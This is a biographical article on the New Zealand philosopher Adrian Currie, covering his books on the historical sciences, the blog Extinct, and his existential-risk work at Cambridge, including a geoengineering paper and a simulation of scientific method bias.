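# Adrian Currie: career, philosophy of the historical sciences and work on existential risk

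## Education, posts and books, from Wellington to Exeter

Adrian Currie is a New Zealand philosopher of science who studies how researchers learn about things when evidence is scarce. Currie grew up in Christchurch and is now a Senior Lecturer in philosophy at the University of Exeter, in England. Much of Currie's writing is about palaeontology, geology and archaeology. Currie's best-known work on these subjects is the book *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), which won the Fernando Gil Prize for philosophy of science in 2019. From about 2016 to 2018, Currie held a research post at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), examining whether science is well organised to study threats to human survival.

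The *historical sciences* reconstruct the deep past from what remains of it. Palaeontology, geology and archaeology are the usual examples, but Currie and Derek Turner's *Introduction*, which opens a set of journal papers on the subject, includes a wider range of researchers, "from cosmologists to archaeologists". Researchers can't watch a mountain range form or a dinosaur grow up, so they work from traces, which are things they can observe now, such as fossils, footprints or layers of rock, that carry evidence of past events.

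An *existential risk* is a threat of human extinction or of the permanent loss of civilisation's prospects. Currie defined it more roughly as a risk that might end the human species or civilisation in *Rock, Bone & Ruin*, an interview with the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH shortly before the book came out.

The third term, *epistemic situation*, covers the obstacles a group of researchers faces in gaining knowledge and the resources it has for overcoming them. One obstacle for palaeontologists who study dinosaurs is that dinosaurs have no very close living relatives, and such relatives are often the best guide to an extinct animal. Birds descend from dinosaurs, and crocodilians share an ancestor with them that lived around 240 million years ago, but all three groups have diverged widely in body and behaviour. The palaeontologists' resources include fossils and extensive background knowledge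 about how animals are built.

In Greenwood and Keel's *Adrian Currie on 'Opportunistic Methods'*, an episode of a podcast on the history and philosophy of science, Currie said that researchers should choose a strategy to suit their epistemic situation. Laboratory researchers with a reliable experimental set-up can ignore weaker evidence because they can produce more good evidence whenever they like. Currie thinks a researcher with only a handful of fossils does better to accept weaker evidence from many sources and get good at working out how it fits together.

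### Degrees and early posts

Currie took a first degree and a master's at Victoria University of Wellington. Currie's master's thesis, *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation* (2010), is about convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same trait, such as wings in birds and bats. Currie argued that an explanation of why a trait evolved in one lineage may not hold for another, because a lineage's ancestry limits what natural selection can do with it. The thesis proposes two ways to deal with this problem. Biologists can compare only closely related lineages, which partly controls for differences in development. Or they can compare a wider range of lineages, provided that they combine the analogy with other kinds of evidence or check the same model against many separate cases.

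Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, advised on that thesis with Ben Jeffares, and then supervised Currie's doctorate at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Currie said on Greenwood and Keel's podcast that the doctorate's original topic was reductionism, roughly the idea that the things one science describes are just arrangements of the things a more basic science describes. Philosophers usually discuss how two sciences, such as chemistry and physics, relate at a single moment in time. Currie wondered what a reductionist would make of geology, where an explanation may be a very long story about how a mountain range formed, and started reading geology to find out. For a while the thesis covered both reductionism and dinosaurs, but Currie later dropped reductionism.

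ANU School of Philosophy's *Graduated PhD Students* lists Currie's thesis under 2014 as "Rock, bone & ruin: an optimist's guide to the historical sciences", a title Currie kept for the 2018 book. The book works through two scientific puzzles. One is how sauropods, the long-necked dinosaurs, grew so much larger than any other land animal. The other is why rocks more than 500 million years old bear the marks of glaciers although they formed in the tropics. The "snowball earth" hypothesis is that ice covered the whole planet for brief periods.

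Currie concluded from these cases that historical scientists explain past events as well as catalogue them. The urge to explain helps them find evidence, because a speculative explanation suggests tests that nobody would otherwise have run. In the thesis, Currie also disputed how philosophers had described scientific models. They had mostly stressed the use of models to predict, explain and prompt ideas. Currie argued that historical scientists often use simulations for the more basic purpose of making up for missing data and deciding between rival hypotheses.

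Currie also taught at the University of Sydney, and in 2014 moved to Canada for a two-year Eyes High Postdoctoral Fellowship at the University of Calgary. In February 2016, the Blog of the American Philosophical Association published an interview with Currie in its *Early-Career Research Spotlight*. By then, Currie had nine articles published or forthcoming since 2014. In the interview, Currie singled out one about species. Biologists define "species" in several incompatible ways, and some philosophers, most prominently Marc Ereshefsky, conclude that particular species exist but that "species" does not name a single kind of thing.

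Currie answered with a case from palaeontology, the dispute over whether *Torosaurus* was a separate dinosaur or just a fully grown *Triceratops*. Researchers ask whether the differences between specimens are more likely to have arisen within one species or between two, and as far as Currie could tell, they need no particular definition of "species" to ask this. So if philosophers should base their list of what exists on sound scientific practice, the general category of species seems to belong on it after all. Currie said that belief in this conclusion came and went with mood. The argument might equally show that scientific practice is a poor guide to what exists.

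While still at Calgary, Currie spent October to December 2015 at the University of Bucharest's Institute for Research in the Humanities. ICUB's *Adrian Currie*, his Bucharest profile page, describes the puzzle that was by then central to his work, which is why the historical sciences have been very successful even though accounts of historical evidence focus on how it decays.

Currie then went to Cambridge as a Research Associate at CSER, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and studied how the culture of science affects how well people can understand, predict and reduce the risk of improbable but very damaging events. Currie appears to have moved to Exeter in 2018. CRASSH still listed Currie at CSER shortly before March of that year, and the acknowledgements of a later book include thanks to the students of a 2018 Exeter module called Deep Past, History and Humanity. Currie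 joined Exeter as a Lecturer and kept ties to Cambridge. The Fernando Gil Prize's 2019 award page, *Bone and Ruin*, lists a research affiliation with CSER, a tie to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and membership of Egenis, Exeter's centre for the study of the life sciences. The University of Exeter's staff page, *Dr Adrian Currie*, now gives the rank of Senior Lecturer.

Moving between countries also changed how Currie described the work. Philosophers of biology at ANU had little to do with the departments of history and philosophy of science in Sydney and Melbourne, and as a student Currie found the people there "weird". It became clear only in Canada, and then Britain, that Currie had been doing something very like history and philosophy of science all along.

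### The blog *Extinct*

In 2015 Currie and three other philosophers, Leonard Finkelman, Joyce Havstad and Derek Turner, decided that the philosophy of palaeontology needed some publicity. They launched a blog, *Extinct*, in January 2016. Currie, Finkelman and colleagues (2023) gave a short history of the blog in *Relaunch!*. The founders hoped that fewer colleagues would ask them "you do the philosophy of what…?", and they wanted somewhere to try out ideas and reach people in other disciplines. They also worried about what evolutionary biologists call founder effects, where a few early members can fix the character of a whole population, so they invited guests. Contributors have included historians, a museum field technician and Carol Cleland, a philosopher whose account of historical science Currie disputes.

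*Against Simple Stories* (Currie, 2016), one of the earliest posts, is typical of the blog's concerns. Currie argued that the world is often complicated enough that scientists should value complexity in their explanations too, even though simple explanations are tempting.

The four founders of Extinct published at least four posts a month for two years, dropped to one a month in 2018, and had mostly stopped by the end of 2019, after more than 130 posts. They attributed the decline to burnout, other commitments and, "we like to imagine", having roughly met their goals. By the time of the relaunch, they thought the field was thriving, especially among younger researchers, though it is unclear how much the blog contributed to this. Max Dresow took over in 2023 and shifted the emphasis to guest posts, and the blog was still publishing in August 2026.

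### Books and papers from Exeter

Currie's short second book, *Scientific Knowledge & the Deep Past* (2019), examines whether being in the past makes a thing especially hard to know about. Currie describes the book as more ambitious than complete. Turner had argued that evidence about the past is systematically weaker than experimental evidence, because nobody can run repeated experiments on past events. Cleland had argued that past events leave so many traces that historical scientists have their own method, at least as good as the experimenter's. Currie rejects an assumption behind both positions, that some basic difference between past and present determines how good the evidence can be. Currie argues that what anyone can infer from a piece of evidence, whether a fossil or a laboratory reading, always depends partly on its history.

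Currie argues that how the thing under study came to be can make a difference. In the book, he divides uniformitarianism, a doctrine associated with the nineteenth-century geologist Charles Lyell, into two claims. Actualism is the claim that knowledge of past processes has to rest on the study of processes at work today. Gradualism is the claim that past processes ran at roughly today's pace, so that small, slow changes add up to canyons and mountains. Currie accepts a weak form of actualism, since researchers have to start somewhere, but he is more critical of gradualism. When ice-age glaciers that had dammed up lakes melted, the floods that followed rapidly gouged out huge valleys in North America. A geologist who assumed steady change would get the history of those valleys wrong.

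The book also defends a way of doing philosophy that begins with what scientists actually do and draws the philosophy out of that. Another approach would be to set a standard for knowledge and see which claims about the past meet it. That approach could begin from a challenge like Bertrand Russell's, that no observation could rule out a world that came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. An obvious objection to Currie's method is that a description of how scientists reason cannot, on its own, establish how they ought to reason. Currie denies that the book's case studies are mere description, but leaves the fuller reply to the closing discussion and asks the reader to accept the approach until then.

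*Comparative Thinking in Biology* (2020) returns to the subject of Currie's master's thesis. According to the book's abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, biologists study a lineage by placing it in a model of how evolution works, then comparing it with its ancestral relatives and with similar outcomes that evolved elsewhere. Ten years earlier Currie had concentrated on what can go wrong with the second kind of comparison, but the book treats both kinds together as one way of thinking.

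Currie's 2024 paper with the philosopher Arnon Levy, "Bringing Thought Experiments Back into the Philosophy of Science", somewhat revised the preference for real scientific practice. Philosophers of science used to test their claims against imagined cases, but now they mostly use case studies, which are detailed accounts of real episodes in science. Currie and Levy think that dropping the imagined cases was a mistake, and they argue by analogy with science itself. Experiments isolate the factor of interest under artificial conditions, while observations in the wild record nature as it is, with many factors mixed together. Scientists use both because each makes up for the other's weaknesses, and Currie and Levy argue that thought experiments and case studies can support each other in the same way.

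The analogy holds only if an imagined case can count as evidence, which a sceptic will dispute. A real experiment can surprise the person running it because the world supplies the result, whereas in a thought experiment the philosopher does. According to a related abstract on PhilPeople, few people object to using thought experiments as illustrations or as an aid to discovery, but using them to justify a claim is more controversial.

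Currie edited *Methods in Philosophy of Science: A User's Guide* (MIT Press, 2025) with Sophie Veigl. Philosophers of science now run simulations, borrow from the social sciences and experiment with machine learning. While the book was in progress, Currie said on Greenwood and Keel's podcast that it is hard to find out which methods are available, let alone how to start learning them. The plan was to have practitioners of many different methods explain what they do.

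At Exeter, Currie has also moved into the philosophy of history, defending with a co-author the view that historians discover facts about the past rather than create them. Currie and Kirsten Walsh have studied how archives constrain what historians can write, which philosophers of history had largely neglected in favour of the finished narrative. Currie has also written several papers on aesthetics in science, including on how scientists' trained, half-conscious sense of their materials contributes to their work.

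The University of Calgary Press gives 1 October 2026 as the publication date of Currie's newest book, *The Science of Lost Worlds*. The book is illustrated by Jim Robins and has a cartoonish guide named Prof. Ichthy. It discusses how the past can be hard to know because it was so strange, with different creatures living in different environments, and not only because traces are missing. According to the bookseller Woodslane, palaeontologists link this unfamiliar past to the present through a mixture of imagination and hard science.

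Currie is also in the early stages of a book about the by-products of research. It starts from the idea that the value of a scientific investigation typically lies in what it produces along the way.

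## Rock, Bone, and Ruin: the case for optimism about the deep past

In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), Currie tries to explain how geologists, palaeontologists and archaeologists have learned so much about the deep past so quickly, even though its traces decay and nobody can rerun an ice age or an extinction. Currie argues that the explanation gives good reason to expect historical scientists to keep learning more.

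### The case for pessimism

Currie's main opponent is Derek Turner, later a co-founder of the blog *Extinct*. In *Making Prehistory* (2007), Turner compared extinct animals with the smallest objects in physics. Nobody can directly observe a living dinosaur or an electron. Physicists can act on electrons in the laboratory, but no one can do anything to a dinosaur. As Teru Miyake explains in a review of *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, this seems to leave historical scientists worse off than physicists.

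Decay adds to the problem. When several accounts of a past event fit the surviving evidence equally well, the evidence that would have decided between them may be gone. Currie (2019), in *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, quotes Turner's example of dinosaur hearts. If fossilisation destroyed them all, "there is nothing anyone can do about it". Better instruments can help researchers recognise decisive evidence, but they can't restore evidence that has been destroyed.

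Currie reduces pessimism to three claims, all of which he thinks are false: researchers have only traces to go on, they are unlikely to find many more, and they can't manufacture evidence as laboratory scientists can. If all three were true, a question that today's traces leave open would probably stay open.

### From one tooth to a platypus

Currie's argument begins with traces, such as fossils. A fossil is evidence of an animal because the animal helped to cause it, but researchers can't tell that from the fossil alone. They also need background theory about how an animal becomes a fossil, such as how minerals replace bone over time. Currie calls this midrange theory, and the more of it researchers have, the more they can learn from a single object.

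The book opens with an extreme case. *A New, Giant Platypus, Obdurodon tharalkooschild, sp. nov* (Pian, Archer and Hand, 2013) describes the largest known platypus, living or extinct, based on one tooth from Riversleigh in north-west Queensland.

They first had to work out what kind of animal the tooth came from. Mammal teeth differ widely between lineages, so a molar's shape is a good guide to ancestry. This one fitted *Obdurodon*, a group of extinct toothed platypuses, but its shape was unusual enough to indicate a new species.

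The team estimated the animal's size by comparing the tooth with those of close relatives, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Giant Platypus?*. *Fossil of largest known platypus discovered in Australia* (2013) reports an estimated length of nearly a metre, twice that of a modern platypus. The estimate assumes that the giant had roughly the same proportions as its relatives, which a single tooth can't confirm.

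In the same announcement, Hand suggested that the animal lived mostly in water, like other platypuses. This inference relies on shared ancestry. Because platypuses form one lineage, what is true of the known members is probably true of a new one. Currie counts inferences from ancestry as trace-based because a chain of causes connects relatives to each other.

There were two kinds of clue about the platypus's diet. Pian and colleagues found wear on the tips of the tooth's cusps, a trace of chewing which suggested that the animal crushed hard prey instead of slicing it. Live Science's *Fossil of Giant Platypus Unearthed in Riversleigh* names lungfish, frogs and small turtles, all preserved in the same deposit, as possible prey. This second inference connects two things in the past, the platypus and its neighbours, and Currie thinks pessimists overlook such connections.

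The conclusions get less secure the further they go from the tooth. The animal was almost certainly a platypus, and probably a large one. That it ate turtles is closer to an informed guess, and the site's age is only estimated, at between 5 and 15 million years. Still, this is a lot to learn from one tooth. On Greenwood and Keel's podcast, Currie said that a single tooth looks like terrible evidence only if good evidence requires a lot of data. Researchers with enough background knowledge don't need much statistics.

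### Ripples in a pond

Currie uses what he calls the ripple model to describe how evidence changes with time. When a pebble lands in a still pond, the ripples spread over a wider area, but they also blur and break up. Similarly, the traces of a past event become more dispersed, meaning that there are more of them and they take more varied forms. They also become fainter, or more distorted, and gappier, as some of them disappear. Dispersal helps researchers by giving them separate lines of evidence, while faintness and gappiness make their work harder.

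Miyake thinks this neatly brings together the opposing views of Turner and Carol Cleland. Cleland stressed that traces spread, while Turner stressed that they decay, and the quality of the evidence in a given case depends on which process has gone further. Currie calls cases where traces are few or poor "unlucky circumstances" and focuses the book's argument on them. If researchers can succeed there, they should do at least as well when the evidence is better.

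### Evidence beyond traces

The size of the sauropods shows why traces alone are sometimes not enough. The longest sauropods, as Currie points out, reached about 30 metres, compared with 12 metres for the biggest land mammal, although much of the difference is neck and tail. The bones show how big the animals were, but not how a body that size got enough food or why no land mammal has come close.

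One way forward is through coherence, Currie's term for how claims about the past constrain each other. In *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, Currie argues that if sauropods were hot-blooded, they must have eaten enormous amounts, which limits the ways they could have grazed. Evidence about how they fed therefore bears on whether they were hot-blooded. Similarly, researchers think the ice of snowball earth was causally connected to the Cambrian explosion, when many groups of animals appeared in a geologically short time, so evidence about the ice is indirectly evidence about the explosion.

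Researchers can also argue by analogy, using animals that evolved separately. Currie's example is the kiwi. Ancestry explains why kiwi have feathers, since they are birds. But kiwi also forage at night on the forest floor and rely on smell and touch more than sight, as many rodents do. Since kiwi and rodents evolved this reliance independently, the similarity suggests that life on a dark forest floor favours it. Currie applies the same reasoning to *Thylacosmilus*, an extinct sabre-toothed relative of the marsupials. By comparing it with sabre-toothed animals from other lineages, researchers worked out how it bit and killed.

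Joyce Havstad suggests in the blog review *Adrian Currie's "Rock, Bone, and Ruin"* that some of this evidence may be better than analogy, because a shared physical constraint deserves more weight than a likeness. For example, how wide an animal opens its jaws affects how hard it can bite and how strong it needs to be, and the same physics applies to every sabre-toothed animal.

Currie answers the complaint about manufacturing evidence by pointing to simulation. *In defence of story-telling* (2017), which he wrote with Sterelny, describes researchers who built a computer model of a sauropod, partly by guessing at its muscles. They used it to predict how sauropods walked, and fossil trackways bore out the prediction. Currie distinguishes simulations from experiments because a modeller studies a simplified stand-in rather than a real specimen. The modeller therefore has to show that the simplifications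 are appropriate, whereas an experimenter has to show that the specimen is typical of its kind. The sauropod modellers also needed traces to check their result, so the simulation made the trackways more informative but did not replace them.

Currie argues that nobody is well placed to predict what new traces will turn up. In the 1990s the snowball earth hypothesis was loose enough to fit various amounts of ice. Once it had reasonable support, geologists could ask more specifically whether the ice had covered the oceans completely or left large areas of open water (a "slushball"), and they had to go back over the evidence to answer. Currie calls the looser hypothesis a scaffold because it helps researchers reach evidence whose relevance they couldn't have seen before. Researchers can also use new techniques to get more information from fossils already in collections.

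Leonard Finkelman, another founder of *Extinct*, objected that this optimism still depends on lucky finds. Nobody knows what the sail on the back of *Dimetrodon*, an extinct relative of the mammals, was for, and Finkelman was prepared to bet that nobody would find out. Currie replied that a new technique might reveal that researchers already had the crucial fossil, or that biomechanical modelling might supply the evidence. But he wasn't sure he would bet on an answer either.

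### Omnivores and optimists

Currie calls researchers who work this way methodological omnivores, a term he had used in the title of a 2014 paper, *Marsupial lions and methodological omnivory*. The opposite is a methodological obligate, who sticks with one reliable system.

One of the book's examples is a burial at the Maya city of Tikal, where people burned two men in a pit in the fifth century. Archaeologists studied the remains to learn how the men died, and used isotopes to learn where they came from. They then drew on missionaries' reports, oral stories, ruined buildings and surviving images to connect the burial with Maya ritual. Currie said on Greenwood and Keel's podcast that omnivores also invent methods and borrow them from other fields, and that in palaeontology even master's students try out new techniques.

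Currie bases his optimism mainly on the success of this approach. His optimism is a claim about what a science will achieve, whereas philosophers have more often argued about realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories are true or close to it. Currie thinks that debate has held the philosophy of science back, because science also produces explanations, predictions and techniques that matter.

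The extinction of the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, shows how optimism and realism differ. Moa died out about 600 years ago, within a few centuries of the first people arriving, and Currie is willing to say we know that people were mostly to blame. The overkill hypothesis extends this explanation to the mammoths, giant sloths and other large animals that disappeared from much of the world tens of thousands of years ago. The evidence about what killed those animals is much worse. Nobody is sure when people reached Australia, and in North America the effect of humans is hard to isolate because other newcomers, such as wolves, arrived as part of the same invasion.

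Currie suspects that the general hypothesis is false, but he is still optimistic about it because he expects researchers to learn a lot about the extinctions by pursuing it. He reaches this view by asking whether the researchers' strategy suits their epistemic situation and whether it has worked in similar situations, rather than by counting past successes.

### The defence of storytelling

Parts of this argument go back to *Narratives, mechanisms and progress in historical science* (2014), in which Currie distinguished simple narratives from complex ones. A simple narrative has few causes and falls under a general regularity. In the snowball earth narrative, for example, ice reflects sunlight, which cools the planet and makes more ice. A complex narrative has many causes that came together in a particular case, as with the sauropods.

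Currie argued that the right kind of narrative can depend on what is being explained, and that researchers sometimes make progress by replacing a simple story with a complicated one. In *Going Complex*, a post on *Extinct*, he described how palaeontologists had moved from several single-cause explanations of sauropod size, such as poor-quality food, towards one that combines many causes.

A complicated story has more gaps to fill, and critics suspect that researchers fill them with whatever they already believe. The palaeontologist Henry Gee argued that fossils are so thinly scattered through time that any story linking them can only reflect the storyteller's prejudices. Currie and Sterelny accept that the danger is real, but they argue that productive speculation shows researchers where to look next, and that speculation is a vice only when it is idle, meaning that it suggests no further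 tests.

Their main example comes from medieval history. The Lewis chessmen, mostly carved from walrus ivory, turned up on a Scottish island in the nineteenth century. The writer Nancy Marie Brown proposed that an Icelandic woman called Margret the Adroit had carved them. There is no direct evidence of this, but few people in that world could carve ivory so well, Iceland traded in walrus ivory from Greenland, and historians associate Margret with a fine ivory crozier from a bishop's tomb. Brown's proposal is far from certain, but it suggests that researchers could next compare the chemistry and style of the chessmen with those of other pieces Margret may have made.

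Currie and Sterelny also argue that a coherent story is harder to construct than critics suppose. An account of how life returned to the volcanic island of Krakatoa after the eruption of 1883 has to put plants before plant-eaters. It also has to use species that lived nearby, could have reached the island and could have survived there. This is a good reply when researchers know a lot about the setting, but when they know little, many stories will fit and Gee's worry still applies.

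### Reception

The jury of the 2019 Fernando Gil Prize thought that philosophers of science had developed their ideas mainly for the hard natural sciences, and that these ideas did not adequately explain how people learn about the deep past. It praised Currie for supplying better ones.

Miyake liked the approach but found the central argument unpersuasive. Currie shows that coherence, analogy and simulation can provide evidence, but he does little to assess its strength. If the evidence is weak, it won't make up for poor traces, and a pessimist has no reason to become an optimist. Miyake also worried that speculation could lead researchers to spend decades building on a hypothesis that turns out to be false.

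In his 2019 article, Currie answers four other critics but doesn't mention Miyake. The book does contain a partial answer, which is that the strength of evidence depends on local details, so little can be said about it in general. Miyake anticipated this and pointed out that Currie could still have assessed the evidence in particular cases. That seems right, since he could have done so even for the platypus, where the evidence for the animal's ancestry is plainly stronger than the evidence for its diet.

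Havstad (2019), in *Metaphorical Ripples*, argued for agnosticism instead, seeing no basis for confidence in either direction. In the ripple model, the photographs preserve a record that a real pond would lose. Some events, such as a disease sweeping through a population of soft-bodied animals, may have left no trace, and nobody knows how many such events there were or how much they mattered.

Currie replied that events rarely wipe out all their traces, and borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Ben Jeffares. A ball released anywhere on the rim of a perfect bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started. But a real bowl may contain dust, in which the ball leaves a track. This is a fair reason to think total loss is rare. But information can survive without anyone ever recovering it, and Currie relies on researchers' ingenuity to recover it.

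He also argued that agnosticism is hard to put into practice, because researchers and funders have to bet on some lines of work over others. But in a significant concession, he now defends only an "imprecise" optimism in unlucky circumstances, the view that researchers will learn a lot about the past but nobody can say which questions they will answer.

Turner complained that Currie had described the benefits of speculation and ignored its harms. Currie agreed, and added a category of "egregious" speculation, which reinforces existing prejudices or misinforms the public. One of Turner's examples was a museum display of a *Tyrannosaurus* making a kill. Currie suggested that museums could explain the evidence behind such scenes and invite visitors to think of alternatives. He also suggested that journals could publish openly exploratory papers.

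The geologist Rob Ixer, who reviewed the book for *Current Archaeology*, was harsher. He listed mistakes in the basic science, including calling iridium a mineral when it is a metallic element and describing the stable isotope carbon-13 as unstable. Ixer accepted that the errors might not affect the philosophy, but thought they would destroy the confidence of scientifically informed readers. Currie can be loose with details. On the podcast, he said the giant platypus was a metre and a half long, about 50% longer than the published estimate.

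Ixer also thought the book's main message, to hope for the best and try lots of approaches, was common sense. This criticism is less damaging, since philosophers disputed what seems obvious to a working geologist. Richard Dawe, reviewing the book for the Geological Society, found it intriguing but wanted a glossary and doubted it would reach many readers outside philosophy.

Currie's idea of omnivory has also reached AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One writer in the field argued that researchers should use many methods when evidence is thinly scattered, as it often is in the historical sciences, but can rely on fewer when they have a rich source of it. The writer postponed the question of which situation alignment researchers are in.

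## The Cambridge years: how Currie came to study existential risk

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER, so Currie joined early. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, explained its focus on technology in an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. Natural threats to the whole species are rare. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs struck 65 million years ago, and a volcanic eruption that may have come close to wiping out humans happened about 70,000 years ago. But people's power over the planet is growing fast, a change Ó hÉigeartaigh dated to the first nuclear test.

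The project that paid for Currie's post was also called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. Researchers usually study pandemics, climate change and new weapons separately. According to CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, the project's hypothesis was that studying such risks together in one centre, with close links to policymakers and technologists, would produce new insights. The Templeton World Charity Foundation expected practical guidance as well as papers, and hoped the work would "substantially reduce" the risk of humanity being wiped out by its own technological success. The foundation later funded a successor, A Science of Global Risk, and now describes the first project as a pilot.

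Currie's part of the project was about the culture of science rather than any one risk. He told CRASSH he was worried that science isn't well set up to study existential risk, because such work would have to be creative and speculative, and scientists have little incentive to be either.

In the same interview, Currie summed up *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* in half a tweet: scientists know about the past "cos they're creative and speculative!" So he thought the new field needed the creativity and speculation that had worked for palaeontologists.

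The two cases differ, though, because palaeontologists study things that happened and left something behind. Currie recognised this, at least in part. According to The Register's *Worried we'll make ourselves extinct?* (2018), he separated asteroid strikes, huge eruptions and climate change, which leave traces, from the dangers of new technology, which are "trickier". For the second group, the methods of the historical sciences can at most be a model of resourcefulness.

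Currie was also nervous about the job. He told CRASSH as he was leaving that his main concern beforehand had been how interdisciplinary the project was, because real engagement between disciplines is often very hard. He was pleased to find that it can work with the right people and organisation.

### Slow disasters and sudden ones

Currie said he was particularly proud of editing a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures* on catastrophic and existential risk. It contained fifteen papers, according to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, and many began as talks at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016. CSER's *CCCR 2016* lists three themes for the conference, each with its own day: machine intelligence, damage to the Earth's natural systems, and bioengineering.

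Research on existential risk had mostly concentrated on catastrophes with a single cause, such as an asteroid, a pandemic or an artificial superintelligence. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh call these "knock out" events in their introduction to the issue, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*. Several contributors thought the focus on such events was too narrow. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas wrote about "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly through many connected failures. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza argued that the greatest environmental danger comes from people's ignorance of how ecosystems collapse, particularly when several stresses amplify each other.

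Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh supported this with evidence from palaeontology. Research on mass extinctions suggests that ecological communities had already lost resilience before an asteroid or volcanic eruption destroyed them. If that is right, two identical asteroids could have very different effects, depending on the state of the world at the time. Researchers would then need to study the stability of societies and ecosystems as well as the hazards that might strike them, and smaller hazards would matter more than they seem to.

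Shahar Avin, another CSER researcher, and colleagues offered one way of doing this in the same issue. They classified risks by which critical systems would fail and how the failure would spread. Researchers can use such a scheme to look for weak points common to several disasters, even if they don't know which disaster is coming. The drawback of the wider view is that almost any problem might be relevant, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that it may be hard to set strict limits on the field.

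The contributors also disagreed about artificial intelligence. In 2018, Christine Aicardi and colleagues, writing about the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature". They worried that it distracted people from the social and ethical problems of specialised systems, which were already spreading quickly. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that too much attention to one kind of risk can blind researchers to others, but they denied that anyone had to choose between near-term and longer-term risks. They argued that work on near-term technology brings in the right experts and a wider range of people and makes developers more accountable, which should also help to prevent longer-term catastrophes.

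This seems right about habits and institutions. It is less convincing about money and researchers' time, which were scarce in such a young field. The two editors didn't say how to divide them.

### The balloon that never flew

Currie's own paper in the issue, *Geoengineering Tensions*, is about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale, either by reflecting sunlight or by taking carbon out of the air. He discusses a project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), whose team planned to spray a small amount of water from a kilometre-long hose attached to a tethered balloon. They wanted to test the apparatus because a larger version might one day spray particles that reflect sunlight.

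Although the water was harmless, the research council EPSRC postponed the launch in September 2011 because it thought there had been too little communication with the public and too little discussion of the impacts. More than 50 campaigning organisations signed an open letter against the project, which they saw as a step away from cutting emissions. The SPICE team cancelled the launch in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for geoengineering research and a possible conflict of interest, since one investigator had applied for a patent on the technology.

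Currie thinks tests like this are hard to do without. The basic theory is well understood. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, for example, the sulphuric acid it added to the atmosphere cooled the planet by roughly half a degree for a few years. But the climate is so large and complicated that nobody can work out from theory or small experiments everything a deliberate intervention would do. Currie compares this to medicine, where researchers eventually have to test a drug on the people it is meant for.

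Currie takes seriously the best-known objection to geoengineering research, the moral hazard that governments might put less effort into cutting emissions if they could cool the planet artificially. But his main interest is a conflict that had received less attention, between this research and the way scientists compete for credit. Competing for publications, awards and promotions makes scientists productive, but it also draws them towards projects that look likely to succeed, and geoengineering looks risky. Field tests are expensive and may fail in public. The work also needs people from several disciplines, while hiring committees often care most about publications in their own.

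Governance makes the research a worse bet for scientists. Consultation at every stage slows the work, and transparency rules can weaken a scientist's claim to a discovery. So measures that make the research more responsible may leave fewer people willing to do it.

Currie looks at two ways researchers had responded. Some dropped the word "geoengineering". The US National Research Council, for example, recommended "climate intervention" in 2015. Currie accepts that the old word lumps together very different techniques, but he argues that rebranding is harmless only if the public exaggerates the danger. Otherwise, it is an underhand way of getting dangerous research done. Climate scientists can judge whether a field trial is physically safe, but they have no special knowledge of how governments will behave once the technology exists.

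Other researchers insisted that geoengineering must never replace emissions cuts. Currie agrees, but the moral hazard argument is about whether it would replace them. Scientists have little say in that, so he thinks critics should put pressure on governments instead, for instance by tying geoengineering research to funding for emissions cuts and to progress on international agreements. He also suggests that new forms of credit could compensate scientists for the extra burden of oversight. He leaves the details open, calling concrete suggestions "above my paygrade".

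There is little evidence that the cancellation put other scientists off. Currie notes that there had been no field experiments in aerosol spraying for more than six years, but says only that SPICE's failure "could take some of the blame". Public hostility and the lack of rules might have stopped other teams anyway. It is also uncertain whether more geoengineering research would make the world safer. In the same special issue, John Halstead found plausible arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Currie may be right about incentives either way, but his case for making the research more attractive depends on whether it would make the world safer.

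### A simulation of scientific bias

Besides the choice of topics, which the SPICE case is about, Currie studied scientists' choice of methods. In *Method Pluralism, Method Mismatch, & Method Bias* (2019), he and Avin built an agent-based model, a computer simulation that shows how a group behaves when its many simple members follow rules. They used it to study what happens when a community prefers a kind of evidence that doesn't suit its epistemic situation.

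They distinguish two virtues of evidence. *Sharpness* is how much a result should change a researcher's confidence in a hypothesis. In their example, a hypothesis starts with a 1% chance of being true and a single result raises this to 95%. By Bayes' theorem, the result must be about 1,900 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Two pieces of evidence are *independent* to the extent that they rely on different background theories. For example, climate scientists can estimate past temperatures from pollen in sediment, because plants grow more when it is warm, and also from the temperature at different depths in a borehole. These methods could go wrong for different reasons, so if both give the same answer, it is probably correct. Otherwise, two unrelated mistakes would have had to agree by coincidence.

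The simulated scientists work on a grid where every square is a method. The height of a square is the sharpness of the evidence that the method produces, and the distance between two squares is their independence. The scientists are either methodological obligates, who seek sharp evidence, or omnivores, who seek independent evidence. On each turn, which stands for about three months, a scientist does one of four things:

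| | Obligate | Omnivore |
|---|---|---|
| Explore (discover methods elsewhere on the grid) | 1 in 11 | 2 in 5 |
| Generate (improve a method, which takes six further turns) | 4 in 11 | 1 in 5 |
| Exploit (collect evidence, which leaves the method less sharp) | 4 in 11 | 1 in 5 |
| Submit (try to publish) | 2 in 11 | 1 in 5 |
| Needed to publish | Total sharpness above three times the grid's maximum height | Evidence from methods that enclose at least a fifth of the grid |

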